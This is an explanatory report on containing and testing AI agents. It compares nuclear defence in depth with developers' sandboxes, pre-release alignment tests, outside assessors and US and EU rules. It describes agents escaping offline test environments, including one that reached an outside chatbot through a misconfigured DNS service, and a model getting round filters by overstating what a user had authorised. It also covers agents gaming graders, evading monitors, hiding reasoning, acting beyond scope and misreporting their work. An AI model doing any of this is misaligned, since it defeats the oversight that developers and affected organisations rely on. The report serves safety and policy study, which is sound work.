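A mistake like the one at Irregular also happened in biology. In 2014, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention moved anthrax samples from a high-containment laboratory to others with fewer protections because they believed they had killed the bacteria. Some may have survived, and dozens of employees were at risk of exposure, though none fell ill. The first laboratory's walls and filters couldn't prevent this because the staff carried the samples out themselves. Anthropic similarly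 believed, wrongly, that its test environments were offline. In both cases, a better check beforehand would have caught the mistake.

### Nuclear defence in depth

Nuclear engineers assume that any single protection may fail, so they put several in a row, which they call defence in depth. A 1996 report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety*, divides it into five levels. The last column below applies them to the hotel's agent.

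| Level | Nuclear plant | Hotel's agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults through cautious design and good operation | Train the agent well and give it only the access it needs |
| 2 | Detect faults and bring the plant back to normal | Pause the agent when it probes a limit |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Block unapproved connections and cap refunds |
| 4 | Control severe accidents and limit what gets out | Cut the agent off, cancel its passwords and restore the bookings |
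| 5 | Protect people outside the plant | Warn guests and banks, and repay wrong charges |

Alignment belongs mostly in the first row and containment in the next three. The case for asking for both is that neither can replace the other. Similarly, a nuclear plant's owner can't leave out the containment building because the reactor is well designed, or run a bad reactor because the building is strong.

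The levels help only if they don't all fail for the same reason, so the IAEA's design rules require them to be as independent as practicable. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and the tsunami then flooded most of its backup generators and much of its electrical equipment. Protections that had seemed separate were vulnerable to the same flood.

AI developers' safeguards have similar shared weaknesses. In July, OpenAI's package service gave the agents both a way out and a place to leave notes for one another, so it undermined their isolation from the outside and from each other. Alignment and containment can also fail for the same reason. An agent trained to be extremely persistent may attempt more harmful acts and be better at getting through barriers. Multiplying the two separately measured failure rates would then underestimate the chance that both fail.

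Incident reporting carries over most easily from nuclear power to AI. The IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency, a body of mostly richer countries, run a system for countries to share reports of unusual events at power plants, including ones that harmed nobody. A separate public scale rates events from 0 to 7. AI developers have published long accounts of their incidents, but often months late, and Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's disclosure. A shared system would let one company's near miss prompt checks at the others. It would not have helped with break-ins that nobody had noticed, so a shared system also needs good monitoring.

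### Where the comparison fails

Nobody can calculate how likely a new model is to get out of a sandbox, whereas engineers can calculate how much heat a reactor core will give off an hour after shutdown, and biologists can often estimate how many germs it takes to infect someone. Developers may not even know what to measure. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. This ability makes a model harder to monitor, but a safety level assigned on release day would have missed it because the test for it didn't exist yet.

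Another difference is that a model is easy to copy. It is a set of files, and anyone who obtains them can make another copy at almost no cost. A virus also multiplies, but it needs living cells, and a laboratory can destroy its samples. The developer can switch off a misbehaving model on its own computers, but not a stolen copy on someone else's. Copying also helps testers, who can run the same model thousands of times from the same starting point, whereas a reactor operator cannot try thousands of accidents on a real plant.

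The biggest difference between containing an AI agent and containing radioactive material or a virus is that an agent can plan. It can study its barrier, look for the weakest point, wait until nobody is guarding it, and try something else when one method fails. Accident statistics are a poor guide to such behaviour, because the weakest point gets more attempts than it would by chance.

The nuclear industry does have experience with opponents who plan, though more from nuclear security (theft and sabotage) than from nuclear safety (accidents). In its 2011 recommendations on physical protection, the IAEA asked countries to work out what attackers, including insiders with legitimate access, could do and to design defences against them. An agent with a valid password and knowledge of the hotel's systems is rather like an insider. Hassabis's comparison is therefore more useful if the AI industry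 borrows from nuclear security as well as reactor safety.

### Would ordinary security have been enough?

Many security specialists think the incidents so far show a need for better basic security practices, not new ideas about alignment. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues that nothing went rogue in July, because agents in the ExploitGym test are supposed to get around restrictions and break into servers. He says the real problem was OpenAI's "sloppiness". Davi Ottenheimer, a security consultant, told WIRED that the company's mistakes were "dead simple".

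One of these critics, Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents never needed the package service. He said they could have asked a person, or another agent outside the sandbox, to put the packages in a store that they could read but not change. He also suggested a hardware data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. Google's Chrome team already follows some of this advice. Its engineering director, Doug Turner, told WIRED that the AI services examining Chrome's code run under monitoring in containers isolated from the internet, with tight rules for any outgoing traffic to a bug-tracking system.

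Some of the critics make or sell tools for containing agents, so they have an interest in this diagnosis. The diagnosis is still mostly right about the break-ins, since truly closed connections would have kept all the agents away from outside organisations. But that doesn't mean alignment can wait. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, points out in Scientific American that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task. Good containment would have protected Hugging Face, but it wouldn't have made the agent any more suitable for a job that requires access to other systems. Ordinary network security would also have done little to stop the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police through a public form.

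Ordinary practice is also hard to keep up. OpenAI had money, experienced staff and an engineer who publicly described nearly the same danger almost three weeks before the company disclosed the breach. The Stack cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had received warnings, after earlier tests, that its training approach could lead to such an incident. Alex Zenla of the security company Edera thinks the breach "should have been easily prevented", but she also says other mechanisms should still work after one mistake. This approach is called defence in depth, and a better-behaved agent would add another layer.

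### Will containment hold against far more capable agents?

Other critics expect containment to fail once agents are much better at hacking than the people who build the barriers. An agent needs to find only one route that the builders failed to close. A capable agent might also persuade someone who controls the barrier to open it. Even if the barrier holds, the agent's work has to leave the sandbox at some point to be useful. If the hotel installs a program the agent wrote, and the program contains a hidden flaw, the agent has got something harmful past the barrier without breaking it.

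*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) gives a mathematical argument that no checker can always tell whether running a given program would harm people. Suppose a program carries out a long calculation and does harm only if it ends. To judge that program correctly, the checker would have to determine whether the calculation ever ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide this for every calculation.

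This result doesn't rule out a checker that rejects every program it can't clear, which would be safe but would also reject a lot of harmless software. It also has little bearing on a barrier that blocks all connections without trying to predict what the agent will do. An air gap leaves fewer routes for a clever agent to exploit than a filtered connection does, but it can't protect the hotel from a program that the staff carry out and install.

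If the critics are right, the barrier's failure rate will approach 1 as agents improve, and the million tasks will produce nearly 1,000 breaches instead of 10. Safety would then depend almost entirely on alignment, which Google's result shows people can easily misjudge. Containment would still be valuable before that point, because developers could use it to study agents that can't yet escape, and to improve those agents' alignment while mistakes do little harm. If a new model gets through a developer's best barrier in a test, the developer shouldn't deploy it without showing that it is aligned.

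## Who already tests agents before release?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all test their agents before release, and each company decides for itself whether the results are good enough. Outside testers examine some of the models, on terms the developer has accepted. The agents work in sandboxes at first. They get access to real systems when the developer's own staff start using them, before any customer does.

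OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides the process into three stages, with a safety review before a model moves to the next. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the controls at each stage.

| Stage | What the agent can reach | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research, including training and early tests | A sandbox with no internet connection | Isolation and monitoring |
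| Internal use | The internet, staff messages on Slack, source code and company systems | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment, filters, and investigations afterwards |

The filters are programs that detect and block dangerous requests or actions. OpenAI prioritises isolation during research because it believes nobody can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm.

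### During training

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that score well. OpenAI says it uses strict controls at this stage because nobody watches most of these attempts and the model has not finished its safety training. It adds that research projects can be larger than anything a customer would run, such as one that put 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

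Since the July breach, OpenAI has put three barriers around this work: a sandbox, a virtual machine, and a network boundary that cuts the whole cluster of computers off from the internet. It tests these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

In September, an agent training on search tasks managed to send questions to an outside chatbot from an environment that OpenAI had rebuilt specifically to be offline. It did so through a badly configured DNS service, the system that turns a website's name into a numerical address. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that the company took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

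OpenAI has also built a central switch, called Control Room, that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The switch works on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher hasn't written a stop function. But the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order, and most of September's delay came after a person had started looking. OpenAI's system now also stops the work automatically when it detects a model on the internet, which is probably the more important change.

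A developer can also pause training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some frontier training after the July breach, followed by a longer wait for certain larger runs, one of which restarted on 28 August. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting its safety rules at the same time. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had insisted a few days earlier that its own measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. The two companies may have faced different risks, but they also had no shared rule for when to pause.

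In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The eventual aim is a safety case, an organised argument with evidence about a system's risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make one as rigorous for an AI model. Even a rough version would require a developer to write down why it thinks a sandbox is secure before an agent tries to escape it.

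### Permission for internal use

A new OpenAI model has to pass alignment tests before staff can use it for ordinary work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which covers GPT-6 Astra, calls this process "blocking", meaning that a bad result keeps the model in the research environment. Some of the tests check for particular failures, such as getting around a security restriction. Others replay staff's past work with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to see what the new model would have done.

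In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol. This may be a large improvement, but OpenAI also found that Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. If the software that raises the flags relies partly on that reasoning, there could be fewer flags partly because Astra's misconduct is harder to detect.

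Once OpenAI's staff start using the model, it can reach the internet, Slack, and the company's source code and internal systems. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. It applies the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons as in the public version, and monitors everything the model does. Staff who use Codex must normally run Auto-Review, a program that assesses risky actions and sends them back to the user.

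Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of its models. Its September 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.1 describes rare cases, found this way, in which the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. A hotel's agent would be doing the same if it told the payment system that the manager had approved a refund when the manager had only asked about it. Anthropic caught these cases only after the model had real access, but earlier than a customer would have found them.

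### Tests before release

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) sorts the company's methods into fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to provoke misconduct. Two of the tests on GPT-6 Astra were made for agents.

The first test came directly from the July breach. OpenAI took the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the hacking test that its agents had tried to cheat on, and added traps to a simulated copy of the test environment. An agent could work on its assigned task or attack the security systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards in customers' versions, went for the traps in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. Astra still solved some of the tasks honestly, so it hadn't avoided the traps just by giving up.

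The second test starts just after Auto-Review refuses a command. The agent passes if it stops or looks for a safer method, and fails if it retries a similar command or uses a badly chosen setting to bypass the review. Astra never tried to get around Auto-Review.

OpenAI also tested how well Astra could carry out cyberattacks. In expert-led tests, the model built an attack that, when a browser opened a web page, escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to take full control of it. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", its highest level for cybersecurity.

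The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra made more unauthorised attacks than two earlier OpenAI models, while OpenAI's own results on Astra's conduct look better. Both findings can be right, because the tests offered different temptations, and Astra may have recognised that OpenAI's tests were simulations, as it usually did with the institute's. A developer that relied only on its own tests would have thought better of the model than the evidence justified.

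Google announced its Gemini 4 Argon model on 30 September (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026) and opened it to developers, businesses and the public on 13 October, according to a second post by Kavukcuoglu. Dragan and Popa report that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

Google's safety report on Argon also assesses cheating and "overreach", and whether the model could speed up AI research. It found no significant acceleration of research as a whole, though AI had begun to automate some parts. Eleven months earlier, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) had described the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. The Argon report has a section on independent outside testing for each of three kinds of misuse: weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.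 It has no such section for its assessment of whether the model has the abilities needed to escape human control, although that is the risk closest to what Hassabis was talking about.

Anthropic's September report covers Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, the generation before Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the report, says that it is more than 200 pages long and that the two are the same model, with extra filters on Fable. In Anthropic's automated audit of the model's behaviour, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. It was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to help with misuse and to believe claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. But it was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit limits or say falsely that it had finished a task.

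| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 |
| Agent tests | Temptations to sabotage monitoring, and tests for cheating and overreach | Traps in hacking tasks, refused commands, and replays of staff's work | An automated audit, and monitoring of internal use |
| Main results | No sabotage, but rare attempts to game grading during training | No attacks on the traps, and about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol | Slightly worse overall than Opus 5, better than Mythos 5 |
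| Who decides on release | Internal councils | Company leaders, on the advice of a safety group | The chief executive and a senior safety officer |

These results can't be used to rank the three companies, because each used its own tests and mostly compared its model with its own earlier ones. An agent that never attacked OpenAI's traps might fail Anthropic's audit, and nobody outside the companies can easily run both. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research organisation, has compared how open and checkable the three companies' reports are. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says the aim was to assess the reporting, not the models.

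### Who decides, and the case of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each make release decisions internally. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The February 2025 version of Google's framework left approval to internal bodies such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision, then informed the board and a separate trust before going ahead.

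In September 2026 this kind of process stopped a release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October. According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), the model would have carried out more complex tasks with less human help. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that on 28 September the company confirmed it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

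Kanchwala (2026) explains in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* which tests it failed. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope and at reporting what it had done. Either fault is bad alone, but they are much worse together. If the hotel's agent cancels a booking that nobody asked it to touch and leaves this out of its report, the clerk won't find out until the guest arrives.

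The decision is good evidence that alignment tests can affect commercial decisions. OpenAI gave up a planned product because of how the model behaved, without waiting for it to hurt anyone. The decision was also fairly easy. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale since early September, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers lost only a few weeks. A company would find it harder to shelve a model that had taken a year to build if a competitor were ahead.

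Other companies might have released GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI scrapped. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 even though its audit result was slightly worse than Opus 5's. The cases aren't the same, because Mythos 5.1 had improved on Mythos 5 and the size of GPT-6.1 Astra's decline isn't public. But there is no common standard for how much worse a new model may be, or on which tests. Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the decision in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

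### Outside testers

The UK AI Security Institute probably has the broadest public record of testing agents from several developers. It has had access to unreleased models and to versions without the usual safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI also gave the institute prototypes of its protections against biological misuse and let it read the reasoning of the program that monitors for such misuse. The institute publishes results under its own name, including unflattering ones, but it can't stop a release.

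Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST. In August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The public announcement included no minimum testing period. Later that year, the two institutes published joint reports on an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model, both of which customers could already use.

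The American centre also did part of its best-known work on an agent after release. In 2025 it got early access to ChatGPT Agent, which could use websites for its user, and kept testing it after launch. It found two flaws that together could let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The early access helped the testers understand the system, but more time before release might have let them find the flaws before any customer was at risk.

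METR is a non-profit and has no government backing when it asks for access. For its August 2025 report on GPT-5, it had the model for about four weeks before release and could read the model's written reasoning. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. Readers can't know what METR would have written without that condition, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

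METR has also reviewed a developer's own risk assessment. Anthropic (2025) asked it to check a report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work, and published METR's review with a partly redacted version of the report. Anthropic finished the report on 26 October 2025, five months after releasing the model, and described the exercise as a pilot for a future process. The exercise came too late to serve as a check on release, but it gave outsiders a view of the evidence that test scores alone can't provide.

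OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, introduces assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, who examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure environment on its premises. The rules cover how to settle disputes, when assessors may talk to employees, what conflicts of interest they must declare, and how long they must wait before publishing. Working on site lets assessors see how the safeguards are built, which they couldn't learn by sending a model questions, but it also makes them more dependent on the company they are assessing.

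Assessors also depend on individual employees to explain the logs, and employees who fear for their jobs are likely to explain less. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committee, after the company dismissed all three from its safety and alignment staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the July breach. They fear that their dismissals have left colleagues unsure how far they may work with outside organisations, and they deny leaking to the press. Their letter gives only one side of the dispute.

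### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

In August 2026 Google DeepMind ran a double-blind pilot with outside testers. The testers did not see the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the company did not see the testers' questions.

Outside testers rarely see a model's weights because they usually send their questions over the internet to the developer's computers. This gives the developer every question. It could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the next test would then measure memory of the questions. Hiding the questions from the developer lets testers reuse them.

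One established way to run such a test is in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. The developer loads the model and the testers load the questions, both encrypted, and only the agreed results come out. The enclave also has to prove which model it ran, because otherwise the developer could supply a better-behaved one without the testers being able to tell.

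Agents are harder to test this way than chatbots, because the developer could work out much of the test by watching an agent use the simulated services around it. Those services would have to be hidden from the developer too. But then the developer's security staff couldn't watch for an escape, because they normally do that by reading the agent's commands and reasoning. An automatic monitor inside the sealed environment could stop the agent without revealing the questions, if both sides trusted it.

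Double-blind testing also rules out some kinds of inspection. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, specialises in studying what happens inside a model as it works, which usually requires the weights. A double-blind test suits a fixed set of questions given to many developers' models, but embedded assessors are better placed to investigate unexpected behaviour. The pilot matters to Hassabis's proposal mainly because it could let an outside body test an unreleased model without the developer handing it over.

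### Limited release and monitoring afterwards

Companies often release their most capable models to a small group first. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra went first to selected organisations through the Daybreak Access programme, with paying customers due to get it within days. Anthropic released one model in two forms, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable has filters that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos, which lacks those filters, went only to a few trusted partners. Google has a similar trusted-access programme called Fairwind.

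Limited release mainly protects against people who would misuse a model. It protects much less against an agent that misbehaves on its own, because the trusted partner's agent has real access and often fewer safeguards. For example, a trustworthy hospital security team could still have an agent that attacks the wrong server.

OpenAI therefore also monitors agents after release. Its software checks the reasoning and actions of GPT-6 Astra whenever a customer's agent uses tools, and can stop what looks like unauthorised activity. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may then review the action and continue. When a business has connected the model to its own software, the task stops. OpenAI warns that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, especially long tasks. The monitoring can also miss things, since Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry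 out sabotage.

### What Hassabis's proposal would add

OpenAI already does most of what Hassabis suggested in Dublin, since it keeps frontier models offline until they pass the tests for internal use. Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations a few days before he spoke. For these two companies, the proposal would mainly turn a current practice into an expectation they couldn't quietly drop when a deadline approached. It would require bigger changes from developers that still run early tests on connected machines.

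Hassabis's proposal would add even more if someone other than the developer checked that the sandbox was offline. His reported sentence doesn't mention an outside check, but the incidents at Irregular and OpenAI's leak in September are strong reasons to have one. Checking a connection is much easier than judging a model. An outside engineer can try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox without seeing the weights or the test questions, so developers have few good reasons to refuse.

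The timing of the test matters as much as the sandbox. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March, lets its staff use it from April, puts it through an official test in June and releases it in July. By the time of the test, the agent has had access to the internet, the company's code and its messages for two months. The test could still protect customers, but it would come too late for anyone the agent had harmed in April or May. A test done only before release would also never cover a model that the company kept for itself, like OpenAI's prototype.

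Internal use can be riskier than public use in some respects. A customer's agent can damage the customer's systems, but a developer's own agent may be able to change the code that trains the next model or the software that monitors it. A strict test before public release could increase this risk, because a company that expected to fail could keep using the model internally without releasing it.

The first check should therefore come before an agent gets any real access, whoever is using it. OpenAI's rules already require safeguards during development for a model that reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. But developers produce many versions of a model during training, and outside testers can't spend four weeks on each. They could instead inspect the sandbox and the developer's procedure for letting agents out of it, test the first version that staff will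 use, and return when a later version is clearly more capable or has new tools.

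## Who could require tests and stop a release?

By December 2026 the European Commission had the clearest legal power to keep a frontier model off the market, though there was no public sign that the Commission had used it. Federal testing before release was voluntary in the United States. Neither the EU nor the US federal government required every frontier model to pass an outside test before release. Hassabis's standards body was supposed to fill that gap, at least in the US.

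### The US executive order

President Trump signed the main federal measure, an order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing models that are good at hacking.

The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models. The director of the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service, then decides which models score highly enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

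The 30 days therefore end when the first outside partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer gave a model to the government on 1 March, to some banks and power companies on 31 March, and to everyone in May, the government could keep testing in April only if the developer let it. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer two days and still take part.

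The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that hides its mistakes from users but is mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The order has no rules on how developers isolate their own tests. Nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so a developer could release a model that had done badly.

Another section directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The main US computer-crime law generally requires intent, so it applies more readily to a criminal who sends an agent into a bank's network than to a developer whose agent escapes a test environment.

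The government did stop a company that same month by using export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Axios reports that an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and that the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. Export controls include no safety test for AI models, so Anthropic had no published standard to meet. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. It released the model to the public after further negotiations and tests with the Commerce Department.

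Companies seem to have less choice about following a voluntary framework when the alternative is a sudden freeze. But they can't prepare for a test that nobody has written down, and officials who can impose a ban without set rules can also exempt a company they like. Hassabis told Axios that the episode was "a bit of a wake-up call".

Some US states also have laws on AI developers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, which many AI rules don't mention, according to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memo from Apollo Research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes SB 53 and newer laws in New York and Illinois as transparency legislation. Such laws make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, but mostly let the company decide whether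 to release a model.

### The EU's powers

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules for the models behind chatbots and agents. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including from "loss of control", but they do not need the Commission's approval before a release.

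If the Commission suspects a problem, it can demand information, test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules from July, sets out how much access it can require, including to the model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, up to everything the developer's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot was meant to keep testers' questions from the company by agreement, whereas the Commission can require that secrecy.

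When it appoints experts, the Commission must consider any contract they had with the developer in at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, but it could make it awkward to appoint the people who know the models best, such as the assessors now working inside OpenAI.

*Article 93* lets the European Commission ask a developer to reduce the risk after an evaluation, and to restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. Although these are requests, a developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission may talk to the developer first, and it can make any promises the developer offers legally binding.

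The Commission's quickest option is an interim measure. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act, so it can't hold a model back just to allow more time for testing.

Stopping a model before release is much easier on customers than recalling it later. If the Commission withdrew the model behind the hotel's booking agent in August, the hotel would have to replace it in its busiest season. So regulators may well hesitate to recall a popular model, even one they would have blocked before release.

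The AI Office also needs enough staff to use its power to test models. Before the new powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Those 40 have to follow every leading developer in the world. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that the office has the legal powers it needs, but that the Commission must give it more political backing, money and expertise.

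### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission's first step, taken by early September, was to ask selected, unnamed developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

On 9 October the Commission's Henna Virkkunen gave more detail to the Act's Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The questions included whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* describes that day's session as a special meeting on loss of control, model monitoring and self-improving AI.

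Five days later, Hassabis and Virkkunen both spoke in Dublin. He suggested offline environments, and she confirmed that the AI Office had started enforcing the rules. Euronews reported the same day that OpenAI and Anthropic had received formal requests because the AI Office thought the documents they had voluntarily provided were insufficient. The EU was therefore already asking companies whether they had secure test environments, although it had not told them to keep those environments offline.

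*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations into both companies that month or in January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the investigations were only a reported plan, and opening them would not mean that either company had broken the law.

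Soares reports another possible breach. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a report the Act required after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. If OpenAI had to report an escape from a test, at least part of the Act must apply to testing.

### Does the research exemption cover testing?

Lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies to work inside a developer's laboratory. In the copy of the Act kept by ETO, a US technology research group, Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions".

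On a plain reading of the Act, a company could test an unreleased model however it liked as long as it obeyed other laws. The European Commission's general guidance page, *Scope and objectives*, supports this reading by describing research and prototyping before release as outside the law. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when something enters the market. It is poorly suited to cases where a model that isn't on the market breaks into a real company.

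But the Commission also told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce serious risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Pistillo points out that the Act's code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, explicitly covers development before a model reaches the market. Both positions can hold if the exemption protects research in general, but a developer that sells a model must also have managed the risks of making it.

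By the time of the July breach, GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, so under this reading OpenAI had duties for it during any later test. The exemption probably gives OpenAI more protection for the prototype, which it never meant to release. The uncomfortable result is that a company could avoid the rules most easily with a model it considered too dangerous to sell.

The exception for real-world testing may not help the Commission much. The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI and Anthropic could reply that they meant to run a simulation and that the agents left it by accident. The Commission would then have to argue that what happened matters more than what the companies planned.

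Under the Act, "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the developer's own use in the EU. Pistillo therefore argues that the law applies once staff start using a model for ordinary work, unless the developer built and uses it only for scientific research. Testing before that point arguably remains exempt. If he is right, the EU could examine how a model behaves at work but might have no direct authority over the sandbox where the developer first tested it.

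It could still have indirect influence. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that regulators should clarify which safety measures they can require, and suggested these might include limits on internet access until a developer has fixed its problems. This is close to Hassabis's idea, but it would apply only after something had gone wrong. Pandit also sees a weakness in market bans, because a company can say it has shut down the offending model and switched to another.

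### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026, a week before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. In it, he calls on the US to set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. The brokers pay for FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it.

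The body would first choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold. Any model above the threshold would count as a frontier model, and its developer as a "Frontier Lab". Everything below it would be exempt, including most work by startups and universities. Hassabis would encourage Frontier Labs to publish technical details of their models, protect the models from theft, vet key staff and spend enough on safety research.

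At first these developers would voluntarily share each frontier model "up to 30 days before release". The body would test it for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, working with federal agencies and the US national laboratories where national security was involved. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) gives the period as at least 30 days, which would be a much stronger requirement than the essay's.

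Hassabis suggests some tests specifically for agents, which would look for signs of deception and attempts to get around safeguards. The body would also check that a model writes its reasoning in a form people can read. This would be useful but wouldn't guarantee that the reasoning was complete. In the Google training run that Dragan and Popa describe, the accidental penalty made the model discuss shortcuts less, and it took a larger share of its shortcuts without mentioning them.

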